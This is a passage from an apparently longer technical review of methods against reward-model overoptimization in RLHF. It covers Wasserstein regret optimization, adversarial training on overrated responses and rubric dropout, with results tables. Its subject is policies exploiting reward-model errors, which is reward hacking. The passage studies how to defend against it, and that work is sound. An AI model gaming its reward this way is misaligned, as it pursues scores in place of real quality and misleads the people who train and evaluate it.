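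Robust optimization assumes that the true reward lies within some distance of the learned one and optimizes the policy for the worst case within that range. A policy that maximizes worst-case reward can be too conservative. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proposes minimizing worst-case regret instead. Regret is how much less true reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy would.

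Suppose a reward model gives responses X, Y and Z scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, and the errors in those scores add up to at most 0.5. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Share of X, Y and Z | Average score | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the scores | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Maximizes worst-case reward | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
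| Minimizes worst-case regret | 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The second policy splits its answers equally between X and Y, although X scored higher. The third also gives both answers, but it gives X more often.

This problem is too large to solve exactly because a language model has so many possible responses. The method approximates the solution during training by adding a bonus to sampled responses that score well but that the policy rarely gives. The assumed error grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

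The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts from Anthropic's dataset and averaged the results over five runs. The gold reward came from a larger reward model, which agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows where gold reward peaked.

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
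| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalized | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| BSPO, which discourages unfamiliar responses | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| InfoRM, a different way of training the reward model | 0.87 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32.5 |

The regret method gained about 13% more than GRPO, the algorithm it builds on, but its policy had moved less far when the gain peaked. InfoRM's policy moved farthest before the peak but had the second-smallest gain. As with the three labelling teams, moving farther before the peak did not mean gaining more. The ensembles did worse than undefended training here, so their success in Coste and colleagues' experiments may depend on the setup.

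The method assumes that the errors in the scores for a prompt have a limited total and that any response could have the largest error. A bias towards length, which affects a huge number of responses, could exceed that limit. Wang and colleagues prove that minimizing regret is at least as good as maximizing worst-case reward when the reward model ranks all responses correctly. But extra optimization by best-of-n would do no systematic harm if the ranking were correct, so the proof doesn't cover the errors that matter most.

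They also used the gold model to choose the initial error limit and tune other settings. A team without one would need some human judgments for those steps, even though the method uses none in the reward.

### Searching for overrated answers

Adversarial training is a way to find a reward model's errors before a policy exploits them. Bukharin and colleagues proposed it for reward models in 2025. They search for responses that the reward model appears to overrate and add them to the training data as rejected responses. They can then repeat the search on the retrained model.

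Unlike conservative scoring with an ensemble, this changes the reward model itself. A response full of impressive but irrelevant terms could become a rejected example, and training on it would also lower the scores of similar responses because the model scores them with the same weights. Wang, Liu and Blanchet group this work with methods that usually need extra data, models or training stages.

Without new human labels, it is hard to tell which high-scoring responses are actually bad. Disagreement between reward models can identify some of them, but searching for disagreement would miss errors that all the models share and could penalize an unusual answer that people would have liked. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn more generally that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up with shared blind spots instead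 of removing them.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues tested a remedy called rubric dropout in their medical and science experiments. It removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The same remaining criteria apply to all 16 responses to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable. Tests always use the full rubric.

Dropout makes some rewards less dependable without changing which responses do better on average. Suppose one response leads the others by a full point on a single criterion, and another leads by a quarter of a point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, both have an average lead of 0.5, but the variance is 0.25 for the first and 0.0625 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce tricks aimed at one criterion less consistently than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition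 and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

The table shows the stronger judge's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600. The last two columns give the change in training reward, measured on the full rubric. All changes are in percentage points.

| Task and policy size | Score without dropout | Gain, 30% dropped | Gain, 50% dropped | Training reward, 30% | Training reward, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
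| Medical, 8B | 28.2 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 | +0.7 | +3.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 | +1.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | +6.4 | +7.0 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | +5.3 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | +2.4 | +3.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Training reward fell by at most 0.6 points and sometimes rose. The best dropout rate varied with no clear pattern. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences could be chance. For the largest policy on the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

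Dropout mainly protected the policy after its peak. On science questions, the three largest policies all peaked near step 200, scoring between 67.5% and 69.8%. By step 600, the score had fallen by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Dropout would therefore add little if a team knew exactly when to stop, but it would reduce the loss from stopping late when a stronger judge can't check the policy often.

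Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each with a 50% chance removes that requirement only 25% of the time. So Yang and colleagues also grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit, which further raised the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

### How much farther the policy could move

Only some of these studies report distance in nats, and they use different models and tasks, so the table can't rank the methods.

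| Method | Effect on the decline | Standard of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious ensembles with best-of-n | None up to 8.4 nats, the farthest tested | 7-billion-parameter reward model |
| Separately pretrained ensembles with reinforcement learning | Only with the smallest reward models, though PaLM 2 found more | Larger reward model, PaLM 2 |
| Weight averaging | Began later as the number of models grew | Separate reward model |
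| Pessimistic selection | None as the number of samples grew | Correct answers in mathematics |
| Worst-case regret | Began after 32.5 nats, against 38.8 for GRPO and 27.2 for PPO | Larger reward model |
| Rubric dropout | Began at about the same step on science but was smaller | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

None of these results comes from people judging the final policies. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons but used AI judges to score the resulting policies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) is an exception among related methods, as it used both human and simulated annotators to compare policies.

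All of these methods can lower the score of an unfamiliar response, but even with better tuning, none can determine whether people would like it. The team described earlier compared only weak answers with decent ones, so its reward model couldn't tell excellent answers from fakes. A perfectly cautious method would avoid both and give only decent answers. This would raise the largest gain in quality from 0.06 to 0.10, but comparisons that included excellent answers and fakes supported a gain of 0.50.
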